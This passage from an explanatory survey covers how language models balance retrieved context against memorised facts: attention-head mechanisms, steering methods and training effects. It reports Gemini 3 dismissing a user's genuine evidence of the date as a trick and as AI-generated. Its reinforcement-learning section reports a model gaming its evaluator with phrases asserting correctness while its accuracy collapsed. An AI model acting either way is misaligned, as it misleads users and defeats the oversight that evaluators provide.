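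In the early layers, the two answers are represented at different token positions. The vector at "London" represents London, while the vector at "France" begins to favour "Paris" because the feed-forward layers add facts associated with the country. In Ortu's prompts, the first feed-forward layer roughly doubled the true answer's logit at the subject of the second sentence, from 0.9 to 1.93. The vector at the final "is", which will produce the next word, doesn't yet strongly favour either answer.

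In later layers, attention heads bring both answers to that final position. Several heads in layers 7 to 10 attend to "London" and copy it. Head 8 of layer 9 and head 0 of layer 10 carry the name "France" forward, and head 8 of layer 9 can also convert a country into its capital. Head 0 of layer 10 seems to copy "London" as well, since Ortu and colleagues list it among the heads that most strongly promote the copied word.

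The network combines evidence for the two answers in the residual stream at the final position. The false answer scores higher than the true one after about the fifth layer, and it finished with the higher score in 96% of Ortu's prompts.

About 70% of the attention heads' opposition to "London" comes from two heads in the last layers. These heads also attend to the false word, but they lower its logit rather than promoting "Paris". When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they multiplied the heads' attention to the false word by five, the share rose to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, a larger research model, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%. When these models answer with the stored fact, it is largely because the network suppresses the copied word.

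### Memory heads and context heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) had earlier proposed that some attention heads promote the memorised answer and others the answer in the context. They tested Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads, on nearly 63,000 prompts that gave a country the wrong capital and then asked for the right one. For each head, they calculated how much its output favoured one city over the other.

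The researchers then multiplied the output of the strongest memory head by −0.7, so that it opposed whatever it normally promoted. The share of answers that followed the context rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. Pushing the model towards its memory was much harder, as strengthening the same head raised the share of memorised answers only to 50%.

"Memory head" is probably too broad a name for this component. Yu and colleagues examined its weights and found that the words it promoted most strongly were largely geographical. On a data set that also covered companies, people and other subjects, weakening the head in the same way made both the memorized answer and the one in the context less common, and invalid answers more common. So the head seems to supply knowledge about places, and weakening it doesn't make the model rely on its context in general.

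PH3, a 2024 method by Zhuoran Jin and colleagues, extends the idea to groups of heads. It uses patching to find memory heads and context heads, then removes one group to make the model rely more on the other. Like the work of Yu and colleagues, it assumes that each head has a fixed role.

The division between heads may also be less sharp in newer models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced Ortu's main results in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. The late timing of the competition is more consistent across models. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to models from four families and found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

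### Heads that change roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their roles when the false context changes from a single sentence with the wrong answer to a fluent paragraph that supports it. In Gemma, a small Google model, they first found the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer after a single false sentence. By the usual definition, these are memory heads. The table shows how removing each one changed the two answers' probabilities.

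| Head removed | False sentence: context's answer | False sentence: memorised answer | Fluent paragraph: context's answer | Fluent paragraph: memorised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

With the paragraph, the last two heads supported the context instead. Li and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that one head can carry both stored knowledge and contextual information, and that its input determines which has more effect.

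Superposition also explains why the gains from removing several heads are not additive. The memorised answer had a probability of 0.03 when the prompt contained a false paragraph. Removing the single most effective head raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Later heads work on a vector that earlier heads helped build, so removing an early head can change what a later one does.

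Li and colleagues show how a single head could acquire both roles, using a simplified network with two layers and one head in each. Its training includes a recall task, in which a subject predicts a stored fact, and a copying task, in which a trigger word predicts whatever followed it last time. In the second layer, C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word to copy and to the subject. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the stored fact. If a prompt contains both a subject and a word to copy, the network gives the stored fact when

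e^(C₂) · C₄ > e^(C₁) · C₃

and otherwise gives the copied word. The exponentials come from the softmax inside attention. Neither training task contains a conflict. It arises only when a prompt combines them.

Their method for steering a model, JUICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), takes these changing roles into account. It first strengthens or weakens each head and measures how much this raises the probability of the desired kind of answer, using only four examples that cover several kinds of conflict. It then discards any head whose adjustment lowers that probability for even one kind of conflict, and keeps the best few of the rest, typically five.

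To answer a question, the model then runs twice. During the first, normal run, the program saves the selected heads' outputs. During the second, it adds scaled copies of them at the same places, with a negative sign for heads that it should weaken. The program uses saved outputs because they record what each head contributed to the original answer. In a single run, changing an early head would alter the output of later ones before the program could adjust them.

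The table gives the average accuracy of three models on six kinds of facts when the goal was to answer from memory. Each range runs from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

| Method | No false context | One false sentence | Fluent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78–83% | 11–26% | 0.2–0.4% |
| PH3, with 200 examples | 61–81% | 41–82% | 39–55% |
| Same approach as JUICE, single run | 77–80% | 59–77% | 53–74% |
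| JUICE | 79–85% | 75–84% | 73–85% |

JUICE chose its heads using capital cities alone, yet it also worked for authors, athletes and companies. It transferred much better than Yu and colleagues' single head did. JUICE can also strengthen the influence of the context. On the proverb endings from MemoTrap, where a model has to write something other than "Better late than never", accuracy rose from about 25% to 75–77%. On NQ-Swap, the questions with swapped names, it rose from 19–39% to 35–58%.

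The fluent paragraphs almost eliminated correct answers, but JUICE restored most of those answers without retraining. The model had therefore not lost the stored facts. However, JUICE does not estimate whether the document is reliable, so someone has to specify which source to favour.

### Losing the context or adding too much memory

*ReDeEP*, a 2025 study by Zhongxiang Sun and colleagues, describes two ways a model can fail to follow a retrieved document. In one, the copying heads attend to the right passage, but its content does not reach the answer. In the other, the feed-forward layers add so much stored knowledge that it outweighs the document. Both failures can occur in the same answer.

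In the invented example above, the copying heads added 7 to the log-odds of "London" over "Paris", and the opposing contribution subtracted 5. The log-odds would favor "Paris" by 1 if the copying heads added only 4, or if the opposing contribution rose to 8. The final probabilities would be the same in both cases, although the causes differ.

ReDeEP measures the causes separately. It examines which parts of the document the copying heads attend to, and it compares the predicted word distributions just before and just after each feed-forward layer. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) reuses the second measure and treats a large change as a sign of stored knowledge. The measure is imperfect because a feed-forward layer may also change the prediction while processing information from the document.

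Some evidence suggests that later layers can weaken an answer the network has already taken from its context. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, used the logit lens to track the context's answer across the layers of several models. Its probability often peaked in a middle layer and then levelled off or fell. In one case, the context's answer, "Google", was the most probable word at layer 26, but the model answered "Apple".

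In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 7B gave the context's answer to 54.3% of questions. Multiplying the whole vector at one layer by five raised this to 75.0%. Taking the answer directly from the best layer and skipping the rest achieved most of the same gain, at 70.8%, so the later layers were making the model less likely to give the context's answer on these questions. Yuan and colleagues chose the layer using 500 questions with known answers. Their experiment does not establish whether the feed-forward layers or the attention heads were responsible for the later layers' effect.

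### A direction that selects the source

If heads change roles depending on their input, something in that input may indicate which source to use. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for such a signal in Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", an instruction to ignore the context or to use only the context, and a question. The model passed an item only if it answered correctly under both instructions. After training on 2,048 examples, it passed about 95% of items.

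They then ran the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction and patched attention outputs at the last position from one run into the other. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. The context's answer remained improbable until after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to carry the choice of source and the later ones seem to supply the answer.

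Next, they searched layer 16 for one direction that carried this choice. If h is the vector at the last position and u is a direction of length 1, the intervention replaces h with

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c·u

The first two terms remove the component of h along u, and the last replaces it with a chosen amount, c. Minder and colleagues trained u so that swapping this component between two runs also swapped their answers. They then deleted the instruction from the prompt and set c to 6 to steer the model toward the context or −6 to steer it toward memory. The model passed 83% of the items.

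The same direction also worked in versions of Llama 3.1 8B without this training. With it, the ordinary chat version passed 73% of the items, far more than with written instructions. This suggests that the signal existed before the training. Minder and colleagues found comparable directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, though each model family needed its own.

This is good evidence that one direction can control the choice between context and stored knowledge. It is weaker evidence that it controls the choice in ordinary use, when the two sources conflict and the prompt doesn't specify which to follow, because training selected the direction for its ability to switch answers. But the models do seem to use it when a prompt tells them which source to follow, since the better a model was at the task, the more its values along this direction differed between the two instructions (a correlation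 of 0.91).

The control also worked better when the model could copy its answer from the context. For (5 + 1)/2, the models gave the context's answer more reliably when the context stated that (5 + 1)/2 = 7 than when it stated only that 5 + 1 = 8, so that they still had to divide by 2.

### Signals that the logit lens misses

Kuleshova and colleagues reported in October 2026 that a model's use of context depends on parts of the residual stream that barely affect its output directly. The matrix that converts the residual stream into logits responds strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. In models whose residual stream vectors have 4,096 numbers, the team called the 205 directions (5%) with the weakest response the "dark space". The logit lens uses the same matrix, so it misses almost everything in these directions.

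Their first test used 64 random tokens repeated once, so a model could predict the second half by copying the first. They replaced the dark part of each vector with the dark part from a different sequence, in four layers at a time. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell almost to zero when they did this anywhere from the early layers to past the middle. As a control, they disturbed other directions enough to harm ordinary text prediction as much as the replacement had, and copying stayed largely intact.

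The next test used natural questions, with the dark parts shuffled among the positions of each prompt in layers 20 to 23. For questions with a false passage, the table shows how often the model gave the passage's answer a higher average token probability than its own remembered answer. For questions without a passage, it shows how often the correct answer had the higher probability.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Control directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
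|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, three sets without a passage | 0.95–1.00 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ-Swap | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ConflictQA | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three sets without a passage | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 |

In Qwen3-8B, the dark directions mattered greatly for using a passage but hardly at all for recalling facts. The effect grew with the number of directions shuffled. On NQ-Swap, the rate fell from 0.63 with the weakest 64 directions shuffled to 0.37 with the weakest 128. The effect was much smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, so its size depends on the model.

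On NQ-Swap, shuffling made the remembered answer more probable, but it raised the probability of a plausible wrong answer, which was in neither the passage nor the model's memory, by almost the same amount. Shuffling therefore did not specifically strengthen memory. When the model lost access to the passage, it fell back on whatever was generally plausible, like the translation systems that wrote about hotels when they could extract little from the source.

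It is still unclear how these directions work. Kuleshova and colleagues suggest that they help attention heads find the right place in the context. If so, researchers who judge a component only by the words it directly promotes will miss part of the process.

### Images against stored knowledge

Vision-language models also seem to settle such conflicts through a small share of their attention heads. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT 7B and Gemma 3 12B in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*. In one example, they paired a picture of a wolf howling at the sun with the text "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA gave "moon" a probability of 78%. Adding the picture lowered that to 17% and put "sun" at 26%.

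The researchers selected the 20 attention heads that most favoured the usual answer and the 20 that most favoured the picture. The picture-favouring heads directed about 60% of their attention to the picture, compared with less than 30% for the others. With the picture present, LLaVA chose the usual answer over the pictured one in 27% of cases. Adjusting the attention of both groups could raise this to 74% or lower it to 16%, while the same adjustment to 100 random heads made little difference. Reducing the picture-favouring heads' attention to images did not affect accuracy on an ordinary object-recognition test, so these heads appear to matter mainly when the picture conflicts with the usual answer.

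In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models, with 3 to 10 billion parameters, pictures of recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact, such as a blue strawberry. They asked either for the colour in the picture or for the colour the object usually has, and examined only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly.

Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads had a strong effect on the choice, mostly in the second half of the network. Lietzow and colleagues ablated those that helped carry the choice. This changed 68–96% of the answers to questions about the usual colour, but only 0.8–7.5% of the answers to questions about the picture. They conclude that these models answer from the picture by default and need a few specific heads to answer from memory. Some of these heads direct the flow of information, and a few late ones promote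 the answer word.

The size of this asymmetry depends partly on how Lietzow and colleagues chose the heads. Their main experiment compared two questions about the same picture, which favours heads that respond to the wording. When they instead kept the question fixed and compared two pictures, ablating the heads selected this way changed up to 40.6% of the answers about the picture. A test with more varied scenes showed a weaker asymmetry in the same direction, but it used only 17 to 33 examples per model.

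These experiments mostly concern cases where a picture overrides stored knowledge, whereas a model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog is letting stored knowledge override the picture. The heads that supply a strawberry's usual colour might also supply a dog's usual number of legs, but neither study tests this.

### From one-word answers to long outputs

The interventions on attention heads show that changing a few components can reverse an answer, and that the network often represents both the learned answer and the one from the context. The evidence comes from open models with 117 million to 12 billion parameters, and much larger networks may distribute these functions across their components differently.

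Most of the experiments examine a single prediction at the end of a short prompt. The heads that changed roles when a fluent paragraph replaced one false sentence may also change roles as the model writes a long answer. Copying heads can copy from the model's own earlier words as well as from the document, so strengthening them might make the model repeat an early mistake.

Detecting unfaithful text partly tests whether these internal signals carry over to longer outputs. Kuleshova and colleagues combined ReDeEP's feed-forward measure with the share of the vector that lies in the dark space to detect unfaithful summaries and long answers from six models with 4 to 13 billion parameters. On the scale used earlier for translation detectors, where guessing scores 50, the combined measure scored between 58 and 77, depending on the model and task. ReDeEP's own detector scored between 57 and 72.

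Both detectors do better than guessing, but their results are much less decisive than those of the experiments on short facts. One likely reason is that the combined detector averages its score over every token, which can hide a single wrong word. Another is that some errors come from using the wrong part of the document.

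## How training sets the balance, and how it can be changed

Adjusting attention heads changes the behaviour of an already trained network. How strongly the network uses its context before that adjustment depends on training, especially on whether the context made the training text easier to predict.

### When the context is worth using

A language model learns by lowering its loss, the negative log-probability it assigns to the next token. If the model ignored the context, its loss on the correct answer y would be −log p(y | x). Loss cannot fall below zero, so using the context can lower it by at most this amount.

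That saving varies greatly from text to text. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek et al., 2024) compares a passage about Emmy's love of playing the violin with one about Einstein's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a passage the model gives "violin" a probability of 0.05 for Emmy and 0.9 for Einstein. The passage can then save up to 3.0 nats for Emmy but only 0.1 for Einstein, so training on the Einstein passage barely rewards the model for reading it.

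Neither passage contradicts the model's memory. Where a document and the memory disagree, suppose that the document's answer is the correct continuation in a share π of cases, and that nothing in the text distinguishes these cases from the others. If the model gives the document's answer probability p and the memorised answer the rest, its average loss is

−π log p − (1 − π) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = π. With π = 0.9, the model learns to give the document's answer 90% probability, and under greedy decoding it always follows the document. If reliable and unreliable documents look different, it can learn a separate value for each kind. These values describe the training text, though, and may be wrong for the place where someone later uses the model.

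*How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025) tests such effects by training models on synthetic text with controlled properties. Models learned to use both memory and context well only when the data had three properties that developers usually regard as flaws: documents repeated facts, documents moderately contradicted themselves, and some facts were much more common than others. A plausible explanation is that repetition rewards copying from earlier in the document, while occasional contradictions keep memory useful too. Rare facts are hard to memorise, so the context remains valuable for them. This fits a pattern that both this paper and *ClashEval* describe, in which models keep to memory mainly when they are confident.

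The frequency of the false answer matters as well. Yu and colleagues found that the more often a city appeared in the training data, the less likely a model was to accept it as another country's capital, however often the country itself appeared. This happens even though a common word has a higher prior, because a model has learned more about a famous city. The claim that London is the capital of Poland, for example, contradicts what the model has learned about London as well as about Poland.

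### Redundant examples in instruction tuning

After pretraining, developers usually give the "base" model instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses. Many of these requests include a text to work from, so one would expect tuning to make the model use its context more.

Goyal and colleagues tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters on three public data sets. As tuning progressed, they tested the models on altered biographies, passages about invented world events, and MemoTrap quotes. The average rate at which Llama 2 7B gave the context's answer rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%, a pattern Goyal and colleagues call context-parametric inversion. Meanwhile, the model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics kept improving, so it was not simply getting worse.

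To find the cause, they removed different examples from one of the data sets, Alpaca, and tuned Llama 2 again.

| Training examples | Did use of the context fall after its peak? |
|---|---|
| All | Yes |
| All except the 5% that name countries or capitals (tested on capitals) | Yes |
| Only the 30% or so that include a text to work from | Yes |
| All except the 25% whose responses were easiest to predict without the text | Barely |

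The second row rules out the explanation that the model had merely learned more facts about the subjects of the test. The third shows that adding a text to every request is not enough. The fourth suggests that the cause is redundant examples like the Einstein passage, where the model can predict the response without reading the text. Removing these examples also lowered scores on standard tests, but the much larger cut in the third row lowered them too and did not prevent the fall.

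Input text can also be redundant for most of a response. If a request names a country and asks for its five top goalscorers, the model needs the country's name to predict the first player, but the first player is a good clue to the other four. During training, the model always continues from the correct earlier names. This same setup causes exposure bias in translation.

Goyal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a simplified one-layer network whose single attention head divides its attention between the context and the subject of the question. Each training example raises the correct answer's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that answer. If, to use invented numbers, p is 0.1 early in tuning for examples that need their context and 0.7 for those whose context is redundant, the increases are proportional to 0.9 and 0.3, and attention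 moves towards the context. Later, p might be 0.99 and 0.9, which makes the increases proportional to 0.01 and 0.1. The redundant examples now dominate, and because the network has memorised their answers, it can lower its loss further by attending to the subject instead.

Tuning can also store the answers to new examples in the weights, which makes the context in those examples redundant on later passes through the data. The proof covers only the simplified network, but in Llama 2 average attention to the context rose and then fell. Goyal and colleagues do not claim that this caused the change in answers.

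### The effect of the chat format

*On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) found that tuning can also make a model worse at finding a sentence in a long text. The researchers hid a sentence in irrelevant material and compared the base and tuned versions of eight open models. Most tuned versions made more errors. The errors largely disappeared when the researchers removed the markers that separate the user's text from the model's reply. Llama 2 13B reproduced 92.1% of the hidden sentence's keywords with the markers and 95.8% without them.

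Tuning had therefore preserved the ability to find the sentence, but the chat format suppressed it. With the markers in place, the attention head most involved in retrieval attended less to the user's text and more to the start of the reply. Manually shifting attention back to the user's text raised the 13B model's score to 93.8% but slightly lowered its score on a reading test that requires arithmetic.

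These losses are small, and the hidden sentence does not contradict a well-known fact. Still, the losses suggest that tuning can weaken the influence of any user-supplied text.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues scored each training example by how much attention the response paid to the user's text, and added a special token to the requests with high scores. Users can then add the token when the answer should come from their text. On four such tasks, models trained with the token did better than models with ordinary tuning, and their general ability to follow instructions stayed about the same. Unlike filtering, this method keeps the redundant examples and lets the model learn a different balance for each kind of request.

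### A fault or better calibration?

Following a false context less often is not necessarily a fault. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned versions of three small models on false claims such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." They gave each claim either as a single sentence or as a short passage, such as one describing Messi's career in the NBA. The table shows how often the models followed the false claim.

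| Model | Single sentence: base | Single sentence: tuned | Passage: base | Passage: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much more likely to reject a bare false sentence but hardly changed how they responded to a passage. Pandere and colleagues consider this better calibration, because a short, unsupported falsehood deserves little trust.

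That is partly convincing, since a detailed account is usually better evidence than a bare assertion. But a well-calibrated reader who knows that Messi is a footballer would reject the NBA story too, and the tuned models accepted such passages at least 87.8% of the time. All the claims in the test were false, so a model that had learned to trust every short statement less would have produced the same results. To check for this, researchers would need to test short statements that are true and correct something the model misremembers.

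MemoTrap provides clearer evidence of a fault. A request to end a quote with "heavy" isn't a claim, so a model has no reason to doubt it. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 followed such requests 40% of the time before tuning and 70% at its peak, but less often after that. Its use of coherent passages about world events also declined, from a peak of almost 90%. Those passages may have been harder than the ones about Messi and others, because the researchers varied where the answer appeared. The NBA passage ends by repeating the false claim almost word for word, so a model only has to copy it.

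Tuning shifted other models in different directions. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base and tuned versions on single false sentences about six kinds of facts. Tuning raised the rate of memorised answers by 20.9 percentage points in Ministral 3 Instruct, but lowered it by 5.0 points in the Reasoning version and by 12.7 points in Qwen3. So instruction tuning has no fixed effect on the balance, and the details of the data and method probably matter more.

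Tuning seems to strengthen or weaken existing components rather than create new ones. In Pandere and colleagues' comparison, the attention heads that mattered most for resolving conflicts were largely the same before and after tuning. Suppressing the five strongest context heads made both versions of the model follow the false claim less often.

### Models that disbelieve the date

Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. The model kept answering that the year was 2024, the last year in its pretraining data. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results from 2025, it responded that he was trying to trick it and listed supposed signs that they were AI-generated. Karpathy had forgotten to switch on its search tool. Once he switched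 it on, the model checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

The model explained the screenshots as a trick. If a trickster in 2024 would be as likely to produce them as an honest user in 2025, they should not change the odds between the two years, and Δ is zero. The mistake is mainly in the prior. All of a model's training text predates its release, so the final year of the data looks like the present, although people always use the model later than that.

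The best evidence on how a model acquires this habit comes from *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in June 2026. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate written responses, often from a "teacher" model. The team had already found in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* that most of Gemini's safety-related traits came from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

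The team measured date confusion with 800 prompts that asked models to summarise documents dated 2026. A grading model counted the responses that expressed doubt about the year, either in the answer or in the reasoning before it. A model could therefore count as confused and still write a faithful summary.

The team then fine-tuned several copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different responses to the same 10,000 prompts, which came from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. One copy learned from the original responses in Olmo's data, which two other open models had written, and another from responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two more learned from responses by the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

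The copy trained on Gemini's responses doubted the date, while the one trained on Olmo's did not. Both had the same pretraining and prompts, so the responses must have caused the difference. The results for Kimi and GLM supported this, as students tended to resemble their teachers. When the team mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share.

Next, the team identified the 734 prompts for which either Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date, and treated them separately from the other 9,266.

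| The 734 date prompts | The other 9,266 prompts | Did the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Yes |
| Left out | Olmo's responses | No |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | No |
| Left out | Gemini's responses | Yes |

The last two rows show why filtering failed. Leaving out the date prompts removed the most direct examples of disbelief, but it also left the model with no examples of how to respond to a date, so it followed the pattern in the rest of Gemini's responses. Olmo's responses to the date prompts gave the model examples of accepting the date, and these were enough to outweigh what it had learned from Gemini's other responses.

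Google DeepMind has not established what in the remaining responses passes on the habit. The responses may contain milder signs of it that the filter missed, or the model may infer from them what kind of assistant it should imitate. The results count against a more unusual explanation, that a model passes on hidden traits only to a student with the same starting weights, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different starting weights.

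The experiment also doesn't explain how the teacher acquired its tendency to reject dates, and it didn't use the prompts Google uses to train Gemini. The tendency isn't unique to Gemini, either. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, a reader reported a quick test in which Google's open Gemma models rejected dates, but not much more often than Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

### Counterfactual examples and preference training

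The most direct way to strengthen the context's influence is to train on documents that contradict what the model has already learned. The memorized answer is then wrong, so the model can lower the loss only by using the document. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds false-context questions from the ConFiQA collection to its training data for this reason.

Goyal and colleagues tested this remedy by adding passages with swapped names to their tuning data. When the added examples equalled 10% of the Alpaca data set, Llama 2 followed altered biographies, which resemble the swapped passages, much more often, but it did no better on MemoTrap. When the added examples equalled only 1% of a larger data set, they had little effect on either test.

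The larger share also lowered accuracy on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test, from 76% to 62%. This is surprising because every SQuAD answer appears in its passage, so a model that had learned to follow the passage should have done well. Goyal and colleagues point out that SQuAD's answers are true, whereas the new examples discourage true answers. The model may have partly learned simply to avoid whatever it remembers.

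Heavy training on context can harm other abilities too. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning the chat model Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text made it more faithful to that text but lowered its scores for following general instructions by 37.9%. Shorter replies caused part of the drop, but scores still fell considerably when replies were of similar length.

Context-DPO, a 2024 method by Bi and colleagues, trains on pairs of answers to the same question and document. One answer is faithful to the document and the other stubbornly repeats the memorised fact. DPO stands for direct preference optimisation, a standard technique that makes one answer more likely relative to another. Its loss is

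−log σ(β · [L_now − L_start])

where L is the log-odds of the faithful answer over the stubborn one, given the document. L_start is its value before training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the log-odds rise above their starting value. Training can raise them by increasing the context shift, but also by making the memorised answer less likely in general, which would damage the model's knowledge.

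*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares Context-DPO with the paper's own method, CANOE, and with ordinary fine-tuning on CANOE's data. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The first four columns show how often the reply contained the correct answer, or picked it in FaithEval's multiple-choice questions. The last column shows how often the source supported every statement in a summary.

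| Training | ConFiQA (false documents) | FiQA (true documents) | FaithEval (false documents) | FollowRAG (real search results) | XSum (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.2% | 59.3% | 52.0% | 44.8% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.3% | 59.9% | 43.0% | 21.0% | 62.2% |
| Context-DPO | 72.9% | 59.5% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 65.2% |
| CANOE | 80.9% | 84.9% | 74.6% | 51.7% | 74.4% |

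A model trained with Context-DPO did well on ConFiQA, a test created by the method's developers, but on FaithEval it did much worse than before the training. Both tests require a model to follow false documents. Qwen 2.5 7B had a similar drop, from 56.1% to 45.7%. As with the swapped names, the training mostly helped with questions like those it used.

### Reinforcement learning for faithfulness

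CANOE also starts from artificial questions, but it rewards the model's own answers instead of showing it answers to imitate. Si and colleagues took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o write a question and a passage for each. This produced 10,000 items without human labelling. In some, the passage states the answer directly. Others require several steps of reasoning, mix in irrelevant passages, or replace the true fact with a false one.

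For each question, the model reasons, writes a full answer in sentences, and then gives a short answer of a few words. Training compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above their average. An attempt earns one point if the short answer exactly matches the correct one. It earns a second if the model can still answer the question when its full answer replaces the original passage as context, and a third if the layout is correct.

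Without the score for the full answer, the models learned to copy fragments of the passage, even when the task called for a summary or an explanation. GPT-4o rated the quality of their long answers at 23.5, compared with 79.7 for the complete method. The false passages also helped, since replacing them with true ones lowered the average score on short answers from 73.1% to 67.8%.

CANOE's gains carried over to summaries and real search results, which its training did not include. It also preserved the model's ability to answer from memory without a document, so it hadn't made the model faithful by erasing facts. Si and colleagues report an improvement of 22.6 points for Llama 3 8B, but this overstates the change in faithfulness because they scored several of the question sets by exact match. On true documents, exact matches rose from 11.4% to 82.7%, while replies that contained the right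 answer rose only from 59.3% to 84.9%, so much of the gain in exact matches came from giving answers without extra words.

The model's high scores on ConFiQA and FaithEval also mean it accepts false documents more often, which is a drawback in a system that reads unreliable websites.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, reward faithfulness more directly. After the model answers, they prompt an evaluator to judge whether the context supports the answer, even if the answer looks false. The reward is the log-probability the evaluator assigns to "yes". In this experiment, the model served as its own evaluator.

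Researchers trained Qwen3 4B on 1,600 reading questions from eight public collections. Rewarding exact matches with the correct answer raised its FaithEval score from 28.2% to 61.8%, and adding the question about support raised it to 70.4%. Most of the gain came from the first step, so much of the base model's trouble was probably with the task itself. The test had only 300 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 5 points.

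But average accuracy on new questions from the eight collections fell from 62.1% to 57.0% when the second reward was added. Most of the loss came from DROP, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%, below the untrained model's 33.3%. DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic, and the evaluator may have given low marks to answers the model had calculated because the passage does not state them.

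A model can also learn to satisfy the evaluator without improving. In a separate experiment on school mathematics, long training on the evaluator's judgement alone made accuracy collapse while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Using several evaluators did not prevent the collapse, but showing the evaluator the true answer in 1% of cases largely did.

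### When training makes a model depend on its context

Relevant documents in the training data can also make a model rely too heavily on its context. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were on the right subject, so the context varied in usefulness but stayed roughly the same length.

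Models trained with more relevant documents did better when a test question came with documents supporting the correct answer. They did worse when the question came without documents, and worse again when the documents supported a wrong answer. Uzunoglu and colleagues call this context addiction. The change in test format did not explain it, since the models still did worse without supporting documents when the test included irrelevant ones to match the training format.

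This seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues, who found that training with texts could make a model rely more on memory. The difference probably depends on whether the model has already memorised the answer. If it has, training favours memory, because a text that repeats the answer does little to lower the loss. Otherwise, the model can lower the loss by using a relevant document instead of memorising the answer, so training favours the context.

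Uzunoglu and colleagues express the second case mathematically. Let I_k(ρ) be the least information about a task that the weights must hold for the error to stay at or below ρ when the context has length k. Then, for any longer context m,

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

because a model with the longer context can always ignore the extra part. A longer context can therefore reduce what the weights need to store. The inequality does not prove that training will actually store less, which is why the experiments matter. They found that informative contexts shifted learning from the fact-storing feed-forward layers towards the attention layers.

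Pretraining showed a similar trade-off. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from books, changing only the context window, which is how much text the model could use at once. Scores on questions asked without documents improved up to a window of about 2,048 tokens and then declined. These models are far smaller than current ones and were trained on much less text, so the best window for a large model may be very different.

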